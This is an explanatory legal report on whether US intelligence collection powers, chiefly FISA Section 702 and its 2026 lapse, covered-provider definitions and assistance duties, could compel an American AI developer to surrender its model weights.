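# Can FISA Orders or National Security Letters Reach a US Developer's AI Model Weights?

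## What model weights are and how US intelligence collection law is organized

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and needs to work. The American companies that train the most capable models mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the models. US law gives the government several ways to compel companies to help with intelligence collection. The best known are orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the main statute on intelligence surveillance inside the country, and national security letters (NSLs), demands for customer records that the FBI issues without going to a judge.

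Congress wrote nearly all of this law before model weights had any value, so whether the government could use any of these powers to get a copy of a company's weights depends on wording meant for telephones, email and paper records. None of the powers fits that purpose well, but the problem varies: whom the government may target, what it may obtain, from whom, or whether the power still exists.

### Weights, and why a copy is worth having

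Training adjusts a very large set of numerical parameters until the model performs well. The developer (the company that trained the model and holds the result) then saves those parameters to one or more files. The parameters include both weights and other numbers called biases, but people in the field call all of them weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, estimates that frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models of their day, need terabytes of storage and that this will grow. A handful of ordinary drives would hold a file that size.

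A copy of the weights is valuable because making them costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. On the estimate RAND used, running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $7 per million words. (A token is a fragment of a word, and four tokens make about three words.) Prices have changed since those 2024 figures, but the gap remains enormous. According to RAND, someone with a copy needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the model had before training, which a skilled holder might be able to infer from the weights.

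An ordinary customer reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), an online channel to the developer's servers. The developer can log that customer's requests, refuse them, or close the account, but it can do none of this to someone running a private copy. RAND worried that thieves could misuse a stolen model with no restrictions or monitoring. An intelligence agency with its own copy could likewise run the model on classified machines, free of the company's usage rules and without the company seeing its queries.

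Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so the company can keep selling access, but it loses control of the weights, probably permanently. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Model weights are unusually easy to identify and locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a discrete digital artifact that a company can keep on central, secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model sits in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. The paper's contrast is about security, but it also matters for law because an official drafting a demand for weights could name the file and the building.

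More than one company may hold a model's weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and "our technology partner Microsoft". Everyone else got access through an API. Even on that account, two companies could have received a demand for the weights.

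### Three things the government might want

Suppose a company incorporated in the United States has trained a frontier model and keeps the weights in its own storage in a US data center. It has customers in the United States and abroad. No foreign government controls it, and nobody suspects it of working for one.

Officials might want data about an AI developer's users, such as what a suspected spy in another country typed into the chatbot, which files the spy uploaded, and who pays for the account. They might want the company's help collecting that data, including access to its equipment or an engineer's time to isolate one account's traffic. Or they might want the model file.

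Surveillance law is mostly about user data and the help companies give in collecting it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, describes both in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The court orders it lists include ones that direct communication providers and others to give the "technical or other assistance" that an authorized collection needs.

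Model weights differ from customers' chats because the company made and owns them. No customer wrote them, and they are not a record of anyone's dealings with the company. Showing that an agency can read a foreigner's chats, or make the company help it do so, therefore doesn't by itself establish that the agency can take the weights. Some arguments for reaching the weights do rely on the company's duty to help, and those need a closer look, but they must show that a duty to help collect a particular person's messages extends to handing over the model, which is a large step.

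### FISA, its titles and its court

Before 1978, presidents ordered intelligence wiretaps on their own authority, and companies sometimes cooperated without any order. Under a program code-named SHAMROCK, the government persuaded three telegraph companies to hand over copies of most international telegrams that started in or passed through the United States. The program ran for almost thirty years, until a Senate committee made it public in 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024), an overview by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, traces the Act to privacy violations revealed in the Watergate era.

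The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1984), a review of the Act's first five years, described it as setting "comprehensive legal standards and procedures" for electronic surveillance. Congress was regulating surveillance that the executive branch already conducted, so the Act limits power as much as it grants it. The Act originally covered only electronic surveillance. Congress added physical searches in 1994, two further methods in 1998, and collection aimed at people abroad in 2008.

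| FISA title | What it covers | What the government must show, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Electronic surveillance inside the US | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the line, account or place under surveillance |
| Title III | Physical searches inside the US | Probable cause about the target, and a link between the target and the premises or property |
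| Title IV | Devices that record dialing, routing and addressing information | A certification about the information sought; no probable cause |
| Title V | Certain business records | In most new investigations, specific facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent |
| Title VII | Collection aimed at people outside the US, including Section 702 | Under Section 702, yearly court approval of the program's procedures; no court order for each target |

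The remaining titles deal with oversight, changes to other laws, and legal protection for those who assist the government.

Title VII's own sunset provision repealed it on June 12, 2026, but directives issued before then (written demands that make providers assist) remain in force until they expire, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Title VII has also been by far the most heavily used part of the Act. For 2025, ODNI estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 and 606 under all of FISA's probable-cause orders. Public arguments about FISA are usually about Section 702, and it is easy to apply facts about that program to the rest of the statute, where they are often wrong.

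Title IV drops out of the inquiry right away. The devices it covers, called pen registers and trap and trace devices, capture things like the numbers a phone calls and how long the calls last. By law they may not collect the contents of communications. A file of weights sitting in storage is not dialing or routing information on any reading. (ODNI counted one Title IV order in all of 2025.)

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, reviews the government's applications. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from sitting federal district judges. They take turns traveling to Washington and do most of their work ex parte, meaning only the government appears. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, statute requires this, and the court must protect classified information. A three-judge Court of Review hears appeals. It had no occasion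 to meet until 2002, twenty-four years after Congress created it.

Communications providers and other third parties can challenge FISA orders before these courts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company in the example could therefore object to an order it thought went too far, but not in public.

Congress authorized NSLs separately from FISA, in statutes on communications, credit reporting and financial privacy. ODNI lists four kinds of records that the FBI commonly uses NSLs to demand: telephone subscriber and billing records and similar electronic communications records, identifying information held by credit bureaus, full credit reports, and financial records. The information must be relevant to a pending national security investigation, but the FBI does not need the FISA court's approval. A rule about FISA orders therefore does not necessarily apply to NSLs.

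### The definitions that do the work

The opening section of the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* defines most of the key terms. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*, Title VII uses those definitions except where Congress specified otherwise.

A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, an unincorporated association with a substantial number of such people among its members, or "a corporation which is incorporated in the United States". A corporation's status depends on where it is incorporated, even if it has foreign shareholders, staff or customers. The company in the example is therefore a US person, and other developers incorporated in the country normally are too.

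There is an exception for a corporation that is itself a foreign power of certain kinds: a foreign government or part of one, a faction of a foreign nation, or an entity that a foreign government openly acknowledges it directs and controls. (The exception does not cover secret control. A front company set up in the United States by a foreign government could apparently be a US person and a foreign power at once.)

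The government has to meet stricter conditions to use several FISA powers against a US person, and Section 702 does not allow it to target US persons at all.

A foreign power is a foreign government or one of several other bodies, including international terrorist groups. An agent of a foreign power is, roughly, someone who works for one. Congress defined the second term much more narrowly for US persons, limiting it to conduct such as knowingly spying for a foreign power or committing sabotage or terrorism on its behalf. A US person does not meet that definition merely by doing business with foreigners or building something a foreign government would want to steal.

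Foreign intelligence information comes in two main kinds. The first is information that relates to the country's ability to protect itself against attack by a foreign power, sabotage, international terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, foreign espionage and, since 2024, the international trade in certain drugs. The second is information "with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory" that relates to national defense, security or foreign affairs. If information of either kind concerns a US person, it must be necessary to those ends, not just related to them.

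An American company's weights do not fit easily into either kind. They are not about a foreign power or foreign territory in any ordinary sense. A government lawyer would have a stronger case under the protective kind, and could argue that a powerful model "relates to" the ability to fend off, say, a foreign cyberattack. But fighter jets and good maps relate to national defense in the same loose way, and the model is a tool for analyzing intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

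The last distinction is between content and non-content, and much of surveillance law depends on it. In everyday use, content is what a communication says, and non-content is the record around it, such as names, dates, addresses and the length of a call. Congress defined "contents" more broadly in Title I to include the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication. Both definitions apply to communications. Weights at rest in a company's storage are not a message, so they don't fit easily into either category.

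### Five questions for each power

The same five questions apply to every power, and the government needs a good answer to all of them.

1. Who may be targeted? The target is the person or group the government wants to learn about. In the example, the natural target is some foreign user of the model and not the company.
2. What may be obtained? The answer might be communications, a search of property, or a short list of record types. The weights have to fit the category.
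3. Who can be made to hand it over? The recipient of an order is usually not its target. A telephone company that carries out a wiretap is under no suspicion, and an AI company that turns over a user's chats would be in the same position.
4. What must the government show, and to whom? This ranges from probable cause before a FISA court judge to the FBI's own finding that records are relevant.
5. Is the power in force? Congress has attached expiry dates to parts of FISA, and some have passed.

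Being a US person gives the company real protection as a target of surveillance but very little as a recipient of an order, because American companies hold the data the government seeks. The government therefore has two possible routes to the weights. It could target the company itself, which requires showing that the company is a foreign power or an agent of one. Or it could target someone else and argue that the weights are that person's communications, property or records, or that providing them is part of the help the company owes.

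The example was deliberately chosen as the plainest case, and its details make both routes hard. Other facts would change the analysis. The company might rent storage from a cloud provider, which could then receive its own order. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service might email part of the file abroad or carry a copy home on a drive.

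## Section 702: collection aimed at foreigners abroad

Section 702 is probably the power people have in mind when they imagine an intelligence agency quietly taking something from a technology company. It lets the government collect information through American companies without a separate court order for each target. But the government may not target an American developer under Section 702, which rules out the simplest way to get its weights. The remaining argument is that the government could collect the weights while targeting someone else.

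### From certification to delivered data

Section 702 collection starts with one or more certifications, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly sign each year. Each certification describes a category of foreign intelligence information that the agencies want. According to ODNI, the certifications go to the FISA court with affidavits from the heads of the agencies that will receive the data, and with three sets of rules. Targeting procedures govern how agencies choose and check their targets. Minimization procedures limit what agencies may keep and share, especially about US persons. Querying procedures control how analysts search the data.

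The court then checks whether the package complies with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and looks at how well the agencies followed their earlier rules. The court approves categories and procedures, and the agencies choose individual targets. In an emergency, the two officials can start collection before the court has ruled.

The court can refuse approval in this review, as it did in February 2025 with a new certification on drug trafficking. It wanted the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to state explicitly the stricter "necessary" standard for information concerning US persons. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the certification in April.

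ODNI's public list of approved topics now has four entries: foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and drug trafficking. It has no entry for artificial intelligence or for foreign technology in general.

Analysts at the NSA or the FBI pick targets only after these steps are complete. They assess each selector, an identifier such as an email address or phone number, separately. The analyst must conclude that the person using it is not a US person, is reasonably believed to be abroad, and can be expected to have, receive or send foreign intelligence information. Collection must also be likely to produce information covered by an approved certification, and the analyst must record the facts behind each judgment. A Justice Department team reviews every NSA targeting decision.

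The agency then "tasks" the selector, which means it starts collection on it. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's briefing for communications companies, describes the directive that a provider receives as compulsory legal process, so the company must help. Whether an AI developer is the kind of provider that can receive a directive is a separate question. The provider delivers the data linked to the selector, and up to four agencies may get it in raw form: the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center.

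The number of targets rose about 20 percent, from ODNI's estimate of 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025. The court issued only three certification orders in 2025, including the denial. A target can also be a group, an entity or a foreign power, so a foreign company or laboratory can be one.

### Why the developer cannot be the target

The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the text of Section 702, contains four limits that bear on an American developer. The government may not intentionally:

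- target anyone known at the time to be in the United States
- target a foreigner abroad for the purpose of targeting a particular, known person in the United States, which lawyers call reverse targeting
- target a US person who is abroad
- acquire a communication when it knows that the sender and all intended recipients are in the United States

The government cannot target the company in the running example under Section 702, even if officials think its weights would help national defense, because the company is in the United States. Nor can it target the company through its Dublin branch office, because a company incorporated in the United States is still a US person overseas.

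A separately incorporated subsidiary is a harder case. If the developer's Irish arm is an Irish company, it is a foreign company abroad, so on the text alone it could be a target if it had foreign intelligence information of an approved kind. But choosing it to get the parent's weights would be reverse targeting, which the statute bans, and it is hard to think of another reason to choose it. The ban depends on officials' purpose, however, which outsiders cannot observe.

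The same ban covers naming an ordinary foreign customer as a pretext. ODNI defines the target as whoever uses the selector on which the government seeks collection. If officials want something in the developer's private storage, the developer is the user of that storage and therefore the target. A government lawyer might argue that wanting a company's file is different from targeting the company, but that distinction doesn't fit ODNI's definition.

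The rule on domestic communications would cover a copy of the weights sent from the company's data center in Virginia to one in Oregon, because the company is both sender and recipient and both ends are in the United States. A copy sent to the company's servers in Frankfurt would fall outside that rule, but the company would still be the only party to the transfer, and Section 702 does not allow the government to target the company.

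Agencies lawfully collect Americans' communications with foreign targets, which they call incidental collection. They could collect the weights this way only if a foreign target sent or received the model file.

### An object wider than communications

Section 702 is broader than the power over communications it is usually described as. The granting sentence in the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorize the targeting of people reasonably believed to be abroad "to acquire foreign intelligence information". It doesn't mention calls, emails or messages, and it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

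This wording supports the best textual argument for stretching Section 702 to model weights. The argument would be that the government may acquire a frontier model if the model "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself.

Existing practice gives this some support, because FISA collection already reaches stored files. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, cites Apple's transparency report, which lists photos, email and device backups in the cloud among what a FISA court order can require. The article infers that a Section 702 directive could reach them too. The neighboring Section 703, on Americans abroad, covers "stored electronic data" as well as stored communications, which suggests that Congress did not think of Title VII as covering only messages.

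But this argument ignores half the sentence. Congress authorized officials to target persons to acquire information, and those persons must be foreigners abroad. Officials can't use that authority to acquire useful information without such a target.

Under the agencies' procedures, each tasking needs its own decision, and the selector must be one that the target uses. ODNI states that bulk collection is not permitted. If an engineer searched the developer's systems for a target's email address, the search would turn up chats, uploads and billing records. It would not turn up the weights, because all customers use the same model and the weights file doesn't belong to any customer's account.

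The certification is a further obstacle. Even if a foreigner's selector led to the weights, collection on it would have to be likely to produce information on an approved topic, and an analyst would learn nothing about a foreign government or a terrorist group from an American company's model. Before the repeal, the government could have proposed a certification on foreign AI programs. That would have let the agencies watch more laboratories abroad, but it would not have made American weights foreign.

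The statute itself requires a foreign target. Much of the detail about selectors is in the procedures, which the Attorney General adopts and the court reviews in secret, so the government could in principle ask for looser rules. It would then have to persuade a judge that taking an American company's most valuable property, without a foreign target, counts as targeting and is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The court refused the drug certification over a much smaller problem, and a request like this would very likely fail.

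### What collection at an AI company could bring in

Section 702 applies most clearly to chats. Suppose the NSA is watching someone abroad who buys parts for a foreign missile program and uses an American chatbot to translate suppliers' catalogs. The buyer's email address is the selector. If the AI company can receive a directive, it would have to deliver the buyer's prompts, the model's replies and probably the catalogs too. This would give the NSA none of the model's weights. A huge collection of replies could help someone train a model to imitate the original, but that would not give them a copy of the original's weights.

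Section 702 arguably does reach a model file when the file belongs to the target. Some organizations around the world keep their models on storage rented from American cloud companies. For example, a laboratory run by a foreign government might train a model to design weapons and save it in its account with a US cloud provider. The laboratory is foreign and abroad, its account identifier can serve as a selector, and the file would reveal a good deal about what a foreign government can do, so this case has all the elements that the American developer's case lacks.

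That conclusion is an inference. ODNI's account of the program doesn't discuss model files, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* goes no further than photos, email and backups. There are limits even if the inference is right. An ordinary start-up abroad does not become a proper target just by being foreign, because the analyst still has to expect foreign intelligence information on an approved topic. And where the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the cloud company has only scrambled data to give. (This protects a stored backup better than a model in use, which the machines running it usually have to decrypt.)

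Section 702 is most likely to reach an American developer's weights when a foreigner holds a copy. For example, the developer might install its model in a foreign ministry's own cloud account, or a hacker abroad might steal the weights and store them on a rented American server. Agencies collecting data from either account could then obtain the weights. The minimization procedures would restrict what the agencies could keep, to the extent that the weights count as information about a US person.

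Fine-tuning, in which a customer pays to have a model adapted with the customer's own data, is a less clear case. With a closed model, the adapted file often stays on the developer's servers, and the customer can only send it requests. A lawyer could call that file the customer's data, but the customer cannot download it and nearly everything in it is the developer's work. If officials targeted the customer to get the underlying model, that would again be reverse targeting.

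### The repeal and what survived it

Congress extended Title VII for two years in April 2024. In April 2026 it could not agree on terms and passed a stopgap to April 30, then a second one. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that, as part of the deal for the second stopgap, Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, got a commitment that the government would release a secret FISA court opinion within 15 days.

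A longer deal seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance director, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew Section 702, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR story. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5 when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). A short extension failed in the House on June 11, and the repeal took effect the next day.

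Collection continued anyway because the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, which created Section 702, included a transition clause. Under the clause, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, "any order, authorization, or directive issued" under Title VII "shall continue in effect" until it expires. Title VII still governs those directives, the FISA court still supervises them, and a company that complies is still protected from lawsuits.

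The expiry date comes from the court's most recent approval. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the program, dates that approval to March 17, 2026, which allows the agencies to continue collection until March 17, 2027. The order is classified and unpublished, so the public knows of it mainly from lawmakers and their staff.

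Before the deadline, people disagreed about whether companies would keep cooperating. In CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, Senator Mark Warner recalled that a couple of major companies threatened to stop in 2024, when the law also came close to lapsing, and said their main concern was legal protection. The Brennan Center answered that the protection continues and that a company that refuses risks fines of $250,000 a day or more. Its program director, Elizabeth Goitein, told NPR that the FISA court has 30 days to resolve a company's challenge. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, thought the risk of companies refusing was small but saw no excuse for accepting any. The Brennan Center has the stronger legal argument, and advocates on all sides expected a challenge to fail.

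A 2008 ruling is a large part of the reason. Section 702 replaced the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary statute that expired before Congress passed its successor. Yahoo was resisting a directive issued under the old law, and the government asked the FISA court to compel the company to comply. The court first had to decide whether it still had jurisdiction. The expired act also had a transition clause, under which directives "shall remain in effect until their expiration", and the court held that this clause preserved both the directive and the court's power to enforce it.

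The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court of Review affirmed the decision but did not address jurisdiction, so the precedent is one trial-level ruling on a differently worded clause. According to the Congressional Record text posted by Justia, Congress then expressly preserved liability protection and FISA court jurisdiction for directives left over from the expired law. The clause now in force also expressly preserves liability protection, so the government has a stronger legal position than it had against Yahoo.

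### A company that had no directive before June 12

Every assurance about continuity concerns companies that already had a directive, and an AI developer might not have had one. No published ruling or official statement appears to settle whether the government could now serve such a developer with its first directive, and the text supports both answers.

The government would point out that the transition clause preserves authorizations as well as directives. The Attorney General and the Director issue an authorization, for up to a year, to permit the targeting. If that authorization survives until March 2027 and Title VII still applies to it, perhaps the power to issue directives under it survives too. It would be odd to preserve an authorization that officials could not carry out at a new provider, particularly since targets often change services.

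The company would answer that Congress listed directives separately and saved only those already "issued". If a surviving authorization could support new directives, Congress would have had little need to mention the old ones. On this reading, Congress wanted to let work under existing directives wind down, and the repeal removed the power to compel anyone new to assist.

The company's reading is more natural if the clause is read alone, but the government's better fits a system built around yearly authorizations. A court wanting to avoid a gap might well prefer the government's reading. Officials could avoid the question by sticking to companies they had already served. Representative Jamie Raskin's prediction, reported by CBS News, that surveillance would "continue unchanged" implies that agencies can keep adding new targets at those companies. But Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs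 the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the collected data would become "increasingly out of date".

The Congressional Research Service explains that once the last authorization expires, the agencies will generally need an individual Title I order, which requires probable cause, for each target. Many of the roughly 350,000 people and groups now targeted would presumably not qualify.

### Where renewal stands

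As of December 4, 2026, Congress was still considering whether to revive Title VII, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law.

Supporters want to renew Section 702 in the lame-duck session, before the members elected in November take their seats, because Democrats won both chambers and would probably demand changes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if renewal waits until next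 year.

Wyden opposes a lame-duck renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to getting those reforms. On November 12, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organizations wrote to Congress to oppose adding renewal to the defense bill. In *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, Guariglia (2026) presents the foundation's argument that renewal should not be added to a government funding bill either. As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include renewal.

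Most of the debate over Section 702 is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI used 7,413 US person search terms in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before but far below the 119,383 searches it counted for 2022. A warrant rule would have almost no effect on model weights, because it governs what analysts do with data after a provider has delivered it.

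S. 3893, a Senate bill, would narrow the definition of the companies that can receive directives, which could exclude some AI companies entirely. H.R. 8035, a House bill, would extend Section 702 unchanged. Reviving the law in that form would plainly allow new directives, so a developer that had never received one could no longer argue that the government's time to issue one had run out.

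## Which companies can be ordered to assist, and what assistance means

The best textual argument for obtaining model weights under surveillance law relies on the developer's duty to assist with surveillance of someone else. A company that runs a chatbot can probably receive a Section 702 directive, which would require it to give the government "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". Weights are information, so an agency lawfully collecting a foreigner's chats could, on this argument, demand them as part of that assistance.

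There is a strong argument that AI developers can be ordered to assist under Section 702 of FISA, and Congress strengthened it in 2024 by broadening the definition of covered providers. It is harder to argue that handing over model weights is "necessary" assistance, because an agency can read someone's chats without having the model that answered them. That limit may not fully protect developers, though. In a 2013 criminal investigation, a federal judge ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to hand over encryption keys that exposed all its users' communications so that the FBI could monitor one of them.

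### Who counts as a covered provider

Section 702 permits collection only from, or with the assistance of, an "electronic communication service provider", as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. A company outside that definition can ask the FISA court to set a directive aside.

Congress put the definition in Title VII and a near copy in Title VIII, which protects companies from lawsuits over the help they give. Title VII's sunset repealed the definition in June 2026, but it still determines who has to obey the directives that remain in force. The categories below follow the wording in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The last column is a judgment about a company that trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot.

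| Category | What it covers | Does it fit the AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications carrier | Telephone companies and similar carriers | No |
| Electronic communication service | Services that let users send or receive wire or electronic communications | Probably |
| Remote computing service | Computer storage or processing offered to the public over a communications system | Probably |
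| Other communication service provider | Those with access to communications in transit or in storage | Possibly, if the two above fail |
| Any other service provider (added in 2024) | Those with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could | Almost certainly |
| Officers, employees, custodians and agents | People and firms acting for any of the above | Its staff, and perhaps a firm that looks after its servers |

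The Title VIII definition includes parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, a category missing from the Congressional Research Service's list for Title VII. If a developer keeps its weights in one company and runs its chatbot through another, the first company might share the second's protection from lawsuits, but the affiliation alone would not subject it to a directive.

### Chatbots under a 1986 law

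FISA borrows its definitions of the two categories marked "probably" from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part of that act, the Stored Communications Act, uses the same terms to regulate when providers may or must give customers' data to the government. So arguments about chatbots in ordinary criminal cases also apply to intelligence collection. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, lists Section 702 among the powers that the two definitions still shape.

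Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that AI companies are one kind of provider or the other, and possibly both. A person using a chatbot sends text to the company's server and gets text back, just as a person visiting a website does. For more than twenty years, courts have readily called exchanges with websites electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries and entries in web forms as contents. Prompts closely resemble these, and Pfefferkorn counts the model's replies as contents too.

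Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose replacing the act's patchwork of rules with a single warrant requirement. Both are former federal prosecutors, and one ran Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years. According to Pfefferkorn, they argue that the act's legislative history shows that a prompt can be the contents of a communication "even if there is no second party", and that AI companies are at least remote computing services. They also want Congress to define "processing services" to suit modern systems, which suggests that the present wording fits those systems poorly.

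Federal agents seem to take the same view. An agent seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data cited the Stored Communications Act in the affidavit, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent in the ChatGPT case may simply have reused a template for email warrants, and the xAI warrant is sealed. Other specialists agree, though. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a 2026 panel thought many chatbots were likely both kinds of service, and Brookings, a think tank, lists OpenAI beside Google, Meta and Verizon as a provider under the 1986 act.

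Most of these writers want to protect users, and they argue that the police need a warrant to read chats. But classifying an AI company as a provider, which triggers the warrant requirement, also makes the company eligible for a FISA directive. The company could hardly tell its customers that the Stored Communications Act protects their chats and then tell the FISA court that it isn't a provider.

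### The company that beat a directive

In 2022, one company persuaded the FISA court that it was not a covered provider, at least for part of its business. The Court of Review affirmed the ruling in 2023, and the government released both opinions that August with heavy redactions. ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* confirms the outcome without naming the company.

The company seems to have offered at least two kinds of service and objected to assisting with only one, according to emptywheel's *FISC Rules That [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023), a post on a surveillance law blog. The government argued that the disputed service fell under two of the categories. ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), a law firm's account, explains why both arguments failed.

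The first argument was that the company provided an electronic communication service. The Court of Review found from the case law that this category had grown from telephone and email companies to include web hosts and social networks. It could also cover car makers and cruise lines that offered communications as a sideline. It did not cover makers of phones and personal computers, which only help people use someone else's service. The question was whether the particular service gave its users the ability to send or receive communications, and this company's service did not.

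As a fallback, the government argued that the company was an "other" communication service provider with access to communications. Judge Rudolph Contreras, who wrote the 2022 opinion, thought that "access" could mean the ability to get into a system, even without having done so. The Court of Review gave the word a technical computing meaning. Both courts found that the company did not have enough access to qualify, so this slight difference did not affect the result.

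Both courts looked at each service separately, and the Court of Review called the service "the crux of each definition". For AI companies, this probably matters more than the result. The chatbot is a service to users, but the private storage where a developer keeps its weights is not a service to anyone. A developer could accept a directive covering its chatbot and still argue, on the same reasoning, that its research systems were a separate matter. (The company in the case seems to have done something similar, complying for one service while it fought over the other.)

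### Any service provider with access to equipment

The Court of Review noted that Section 702 was due for renewal and that the government could ask Congress to change the definition, which the government then did. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, the April 2024 law that renewed Title VII, added a category for any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It excluded entities that serve primarily as a hotel or other public accommodation, a dwelling, a community facility or a food service establishment.

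Almost every business provides some service and has a phone or a wifi router. Brennan Center's *RISAA’s Surveillance Expansion* argued that the category would include barber shops, laundromats, dentists' offices and commercial landlords. It quoted Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who had advised the FISA court in the case as an outside expert. He thought the need to exempt ordinary places such as hotels and coffee shops showed how broad the definition was.

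The wording was broad because the type of provider in the case was classified. In a May 2024 letter, the Brennan Center (2024) and two dozen other groups said that the administration had deliberately asked for much wider language to avoid naming it. By then The New York Times had reported that the case concerned data centers for cloud computing, and Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had more or less said so on the Senate floor.

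Officials answered that the change was narrow in practice. Attorney General Merrick Garland called it "technical", and the Justice Department promised in writing to use it only for the type of provider in the case. Senator Ron Wyden replied that the promise was "worth nothing", because it did not bind even the administration that made it, according to The Intercept (2024).

Warner conceded that the provision "could have been drafted better" and promised a fix. The text of the fix, which the advocacy group Restore the Fourth published, would have limited the new category to the type of service in the two opinions and required officials to tell the FISA court what equipment they meant to access and what form of help they wanted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that the final defense bill of December 2024 left the fix out. The broad wording was therefore still law when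 Title VII was repealed, and it applies to the surviving directives.

A developer with a public chatbot was probably covered already, so the new category mostly removes its remaining arguments that it wasn't. The category matters more for developers that offer no chat service and for owners of buildings that house AI servers. Cloud data centers, where developers commonly rent space to run their models, are covered even if the government keeps its promise to apply the category narrowly. Officials could serve an order on the data center without telling the developer.

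The Brennan Center warned that a business unable to pick out one person's messages might have to give the NSA direct access to its equipment. At an AI data center, that could put government equipment on the same network as the weights, which is a real security concern. The Brennan Center nonetheless accepted the government's claim that Section 702 still allowed officials to target only foreigners abroad. The new category greatly increased the number of companies that might have to help, but it did not itself widen the kinds of information officials could collect.

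### Necessary for what?

A directive requires help with "the acquisition", meaning collection that officials have already authorized against foreigners abroad. In a 2022 opinion, the FISA court described the duty as providing assistance "in conducting authorized Section 702 acquisitions". The government therefore needs a lawful target and a lawful category of information before it can ask for help, and the help cannot include things it had no authority to collect. A company that must help agents collect a target's communications does not have to hand over its own systems as part of that help.

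Section 702 also requires minimal interference with the service the provider gives the target. Congress seems to have had in mind a phone or email company that keeps serving a customer while agents monitor that customer's communications. Copying a developer's model weights, a trade secret worth billions of dollars, is a different kind of assistance.

Title I, which covers wiretaps, has its own assistance clause, and the repeal of Title VII did not affect it. As quoted by ZwillGen, the clause requires any "specified person" to furnish "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary to accomplish the ...". Title III has a matching clause for physical searches. ZwillGen reads both as broader than the Section 702 clause because the recipient does not have to be a covered provider. So a developer that successfully argued it was not a covered provider could still receive a Title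 I order. But the help would again have to be necessary to the surveillance, and the surveillance requires a judge to find probable cause about a target.

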